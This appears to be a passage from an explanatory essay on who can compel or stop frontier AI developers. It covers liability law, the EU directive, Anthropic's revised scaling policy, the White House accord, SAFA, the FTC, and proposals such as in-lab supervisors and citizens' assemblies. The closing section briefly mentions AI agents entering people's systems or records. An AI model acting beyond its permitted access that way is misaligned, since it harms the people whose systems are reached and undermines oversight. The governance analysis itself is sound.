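A family may have copies of a relative's conversations, but not the company's safety tests, internal warnings or reasons for releasing the model. Courts can order the company to hand these over. In the petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases, disclosure was expected to involve terabytes of data and the questioning of company staff and expert witnesses under oath. That is far more than the public learns from a system card, though a plaintiff may have to defeat a motion to dismiss before seeing much of it.

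The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, the point OpenAI disputes in Florida. If a company doesn't disclose evidence after a proper court order, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not discrimination or a loss of privacy alone.

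Other affected people may never see what a court makes a developer disclose. Judges can keep trade secrets and private conversations confidential, and the two sides can settle before a trial makes the evidence public. A grieving family may have good reasons to accept a confidential settlement, even if the documents would have helped another family prove its case.

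## Who can compel or stop a developer

Lawsuits mostly follow an injury, and a family that wins one seldom gets to decide what the company does next. Stopping a training run or a release before it causes harm requires the authority to give the developer a binding order. By December 2026, few bodies had that authority over a frontier developer, though many could put pressure on one.

### From reputation to a licence

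The table lists seven sources of force, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Source of force | Who can invoke it | What it can compel | How a developer can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Anyone | Nothing directly, though bad publicity can cost a company customers and staff | Wait for attention to move on |
| Published promise | Nobody, unless a law makes it enforceable | What the company said it would do | Rewrite the promise |
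| Contract | The other party | What the contract specifies, or damages | Negotiate exceptions, pay, or let it expire |
| Company charter | Directors, some shareholders and sometimes an attorney general | Attention to a stated mission, and occasionally a halt to a release | Amend the charter or replace the directors |
| Purchasing conditions | The customer | Changes to what the customer buys | Give up the sale |
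| Regulation | A public authority | Reports, tests, repairs and fines | Stay outside the definitions, pay the fine or challenge it in court |
| Licensing | The licensing authority | Proof of safety before the company may act | Move abroad, or use a model only internally if the licence covers releases |

The order is only rough, because a contract that lets an outsider halt a release is stronger than a regulation with a small fine. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If finishing a safety test would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $100 million, skipping the test and paying a $1 million fine would save it $99 million. A power to block the release works better because the developer can't profit from breaking the rule.

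A developer's charter can include the power to stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions that let its Safety and Security Committee halt a release, even one that the company's own thresholds would allow. But the committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large financial stake in the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A translator who has lost her clients to Claude could not sue on this ground unless she and her fellow plaintiffs owned that much stock.

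No American authority licenses frontier models. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), an executive order in June 2026 created a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to new models and gave the National Security Agency a central role. China comes closer to licensing because companies generally must pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot before launching it. Chinese officials also check whether the chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, so a licence can protect a government as well as the public.

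### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the dangers. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason for replacing its pledge was that a pause by one developer could let less careful ones set the pace and make the world less safe. It had also found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, might be impossible for any company acting alone. The company had hoped its policy would encourage governments to adopt similar rules, but they had been slow to act. In place of the pledge, it now publishes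 safety goals and regular risk reports.

These are serious reasons, and revising a promise openly is better than ignoring it. But the problem of less careful rivals already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise that lapses when competition is close also gives a hospital little protection, because that is when a developer will be most tempted to hurry.

Outsiders could criticise the change but had no way to block it. California's law makes such promises somewhat more binding. A large developer must follow the safety framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. The developer can still change the framework, even to make it less strict, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the state can enforce only the current version.

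### The White House accord

In September 2026, the leaders of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint promise by the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves at regular meetings.

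Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

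Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them, and the company chooses its own auditor. Any force the accord has probably comes from the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president, who has not been pushing for caution. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts that Trump had threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down.

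Affected people have no seat in any of the four layers. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This outreach could give affected people a hearing, but it would not entitle them to one.

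### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. No launch was known by early December.

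Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not originally want to set up a safety organization alone. The Chinese report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) says the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator but stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. It then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. The planned organization, SAFA, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier safety promises require, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself.

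Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, while no such agency oversees SAFA. A brokerage firm generally has to join FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion can end its business, whereas an AI developer expelled from SAFA could carry on as before. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

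SAFA could still do some good if its accreditation rules excluded weak auditors, or if insurers and large customers insisted on its standards. FINRA, the companies' model for SAFA, has more public than industry members on its board, so the companies could reserve seats for outsiders without departing from that model. Those seats would do little for data workers or people living near data centres if the companies filled them with retired officials. The people reportedly considered for SAFA's leading posts are former officials, investors and AI researchers.

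### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, has much stronger powers than either of these voluntary schemes. It can demand documents, sue over unfair or deceptive practices and obtain binding orders. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revealed an industry-wide investigation into AI's potential harms to consumers. The investigation is not known to have led to a complaint or settlement so far.

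The timing makes the FTC's purpose unclear. Ferguson attended the signing of the accord, announced an investigation of several signatories the next morning, and joined the Super Intelligence Force days later. He is now investigating companies while helping to manage the government's relationship with them. Austin also points out that the accord lets the companies meet to agree on safety standards, which looks like an informal exemption from competition law. The administration could allow the cooperation it likes while threatening to prosecute any agreement to slow AI development.

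Anyone can report a company to the FTC, but the agency doesn't have to act, and the FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue. The Justice Department's new task force is even further removed from affected communities. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, with a focus on protecting American technology from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. That may reduce some harm done with AI models, but it mostly targets people who abuse them rather than developers that release them too early.

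### European and Australian powers

The European Commission can take a general-purpose model off the market because of its risks, a power no American federal agency clearly has. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself or through appointed experts, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

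The European Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Even a 1 in 10 chance of paying that would have an expected cost of €120 million, more than the gain from skipping a month of tests in the earlier example. These powers were only four months old in December 2026, so it is too early to tell how willing the Commission is to use them. A developer can avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose a very large market. Affected people can send the Commission information but can't make it open a case.

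The Australian government wants similar powers. Its planned standards would apply to every frontier AI company that operates in the country and require security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports to the government (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). The government hasn't published a draft law or said which models the law would cover. It also hasn't given details of the financial penalties it promises, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator*.

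### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that would work inside a developer, whichever country it operates in.

A developer's record of important decisions would name an owner for each one. Because a release is often the last of hundreds of decisions, the record would also have to cover earlier ones, such as which tests the developer ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

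A second proposal would place a supervisor inside each laboratory, with an employee's access and the authority to halt three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. Participating laboratories would pay the supervisors through a common fund, so that no laboratory paid its own. Supervisors would not report to the laboratory's chief executive, who therefore couldn't dismiss them. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

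Under the third measure, developers would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review specified in advance. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days, and one review team needs 90 days to check each. After 360 days, the developer would have built six models. The team would have checked three and be working on the fourth, with two more waiting. A second team would clear the backlog, so the gap could mean that there are too few reviewers or that development is dangerously fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the developer to state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step. They don't treat any ratio between the two times as a safety limit.

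A developer could publish its records, its two times and its rule without anyone else's agreement. The power to stop a developer would need a contract that provided for a short emergency halt, a right of appeal and publication of every override. The contract would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign wasn't bound alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing a costly halt might withdraw or move the work abroad, and that only a law could bind an unwilling company.

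The supervisor would have better information than any citizens' panel and could act quickly enough to matter, because they would already be in the building when a problem appeared. Enforcement would be strong until a company left the contract. The mandate is the weakest part. The laboratories would create the supervisor by agreement and the public would only read a summary, so a hospital exposed to a model's risks would have no say in choosing the person who protects it.

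Having a power also doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest powers. The three measures are untested in AI. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### A council that chooses constitutions

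In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes using the government's purchasing power to influence AI developers. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions for AI models. A developer could sell models to the federal government only if it trained them on one of the three.

Council members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select constitutions from candidates submitted by developers, research organisations and any members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, would assess the candidates and study how models trained on them performed. If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate, the center could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

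Random selection gives the council some claim to speak for Americans, but none to speak for people in other countries affected by the same models. The council's three months of briefing is far more than most mini-publics get, but experts from government and industry would compile the materials, and developers would submit some of the candidate constitutions. AI can change a lot in two years, so the plan relies heavily on the federal body noticing when a constitution has become outdated.

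Frazier would let developers ignore the council if they gave up federal contracts, which he thinks few would do. He also expects large firms to prefer models that meet the same standard. Both predictions are guesses, and a company that earned 2% of its revenue from the federal government might give that up if the rules would cost it more elsewhere. Letting developers choose among three constitutions also weakens the council's influence, because each developer could pick the one closest to what it already does. If the council had chosen a developer's own document, that developer would not have to change anything.

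A government that buys AI models may not want developers to be more cautious. In early 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A council chosen by lot might protect such limits from officials, but only if a law prevented those officials from overruling it. A constitution for a model governs what the model does, but it would not settle how long the developer must test the model or whether to release it.

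### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore and Audrey Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity to help set the pace of frontier AI, independently of developers and national governments. They argue that companies and countries are in a "stag hunt", a situation from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each is tempted to leave for a hare because he lacks assurance that the others will stay.

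Some invented numbers show how much assurance matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of six companies, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all five rivals will. If each rival is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance is:

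0.9^5 = 59%

The company will therefore race, even though it thinks each rival is very likely to cooperate. If each rival were 95% likely to cooperate, the chance that all of them would cooperate would rise to 77%, and slowing down would be the better choice.

Landemore and Tang say that such assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Their assembly is meant to be the witness, and evaluators inside the companies could do the verification. The Chinese government might more readily believe a panel of ordinary people from many countries than an evaluator chosen by an American company, and the US government might more readily believe the panel than a Chinese ministry.

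The argument depends heavily on how much a company values racing. If it assigns a value of 12 to racing alone, more than to a shared slowdown, it will race even when it is certain that everyone else will slow down, and no witness can change that. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. A chief executive who doubts that AI could cause such a disaster would assign different values.

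Neither the US nor the Chinese government has given such an assembly a mandate. If it had 100 members, each would represent about 82 million people, and they would know only what evaluators could tell them after redactions. It might take about as long as the 2021 Global Assembly, in which 100 people chosen by lottery spent 68 hours over 11 weeks discussing the climate crisis. They presented their declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow during that period, but governments had no duty to respond. An AI assembly would also have to rely on persuasion, though a public finding that one company was racing could give its rivals' governments a reason to act.

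### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta lets an outside body, the Oversight Board, overrule its decisions about what to remove from its social networks and what to leave up. The board began taking cases in October 2020. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and they are not chosen by lot.

| Subject | Force of the board's view |
|---|---|
| Whether a particular post stays up | Binding, unless carrying it out would break the law |
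| Changes to Meta's policies | Advisory, but Meta must reply publicly, normally within 60 days |
| Wider questions that Meta refers to the board | Advisory |
| Product design and the release of AI models | Outside the board's remit |

A 2023 case shows the difference between the first two rows. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. The board told Meta to remove the video, and it did. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, and Meta refused.

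Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, committing $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust makes it difficult for Meta to respond to an unwelcome decision by immediately withholding salaries. But the board will eventually need more money, and Meta decides whether to provide it.

The board also depends on Meta for facts. While it was reviewing Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Meta declined to answer seven. The board can hear very few cases. In 2021 users sent it more than a million appeals, and it published 20 decisions. A decision can affect many similar posts, but nearly everyone who appealed got no ruling. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme. The board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily.

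An AI developer could give a similar board binding power over individual decisions, such as whether an account was wrongly closed. A binding decision on a release would cost far more than restoring a post, so a company would have a much stronger reason to keep releases outside the board's remit. The board shows that a company can give up a power by contract and accept rulings against it, but also how easily the company can keep the larger decisions for itself.

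### The case against more participation

Some critics think new forums of this kind are a mistake in principle. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI, for five reasons. Many decisions about AI don't need democratic approval to be legitimate, since people don't normally vote on how private firms design their products. Democracies already have legislatures, agencies and courts that can govern AI. Participation takes time and money, which favours people who have both. Participants who look at one system at a time may miss wider moral problems. And participation is often the wrong response to injustice, because someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit needs the benefit more than a chance to participate.

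The objection that participation burdens people has force, because a separate panel for every chatbot feature would tire people out and favor groups with paid staff. The argument that existing institutions are enough is less convincing for frontier models, at least in the United States, where neither voters nor Congress has given any agency clear power to stop a dangerous release. Himmelreich can reply that the government should create that power, since he wants to make public administration itself more democratic instead of adding separate forms of participation. His view therefore rules out the global assembly more clearly than it rules out a regulator that must consult affected people and explain its decisions.

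### The case for private governance

Because Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, which would compete to oversee developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

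Competition would let the bodies try different methods, and one body's poor standard wouldn't have to become the rule for everyone. Ball also wants them to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because models change too quickly to regulate well one by one. Their oversight would then cover models used only inside a company, which laws triggered by a public release often don't cover.

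Developers might choose the most lenient private body, as they might under California's SB 813. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this and would keep the bodies under government supervision that SAFA's founders have not arranged. But a woman whose stalker used a certified chatbot to plan threats could still lose her claim against the developer, even though she had no part in the bargain. The case for private governance would be stronger if the bodies had to compensate such victims, or if affected people could ask the government to withdraw a body's authority.

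### The case for elected governments

Unlike a panel or private body, a government can pass a law that binds companies whether or not they agree, send inspectors, and ask a court to enforce an order. Elections are usually open to every adult citizen, while a mini-public gives a say only to a hundred people chosen by lottery. Ministers also have to weigh AI safety against hospitals, schools and defence. Voters can remove ministers who choose badly, but a mini-public disbands once it has made its recommendation.

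A government can act fairly quickly when it wants to. Australia announced its plan for a regulator 47 days after the public learned of the Medicare breach, but it doesn't expect to introduce a bill until 2027.

Elections are an imprecise way to control a developer, however, because people vote on many issues at once. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, while the administration they had elected wanted to go faster. A majority that large makes it hard to treat the election as approval of the administration's AI policy, though poll opinions can be shallow and people may care less about AI than about the issues that decided their vote.

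People abroad who aren't US citizens can't vote in American elections, but their own governments can set conditions for doing business in their countries. This works best for large markets such as the EU. Smaller countries have less leverage, and a company may leave rather than comply.

These limits are an argument for giving affected people legal rights, such as a right to make the regulator answer a complaint or to be told when an agent has entered their systems. The law could also require a regulator to hear from a citizens' panel before setting a limit on risk, and to give reasons if it departs from the panel's view. Australia could still include such rights in its bill. The plan it announced in November requires developers to notify the government of an incident, but doesn't mention notifying the people whose systems or records an agent has reached.
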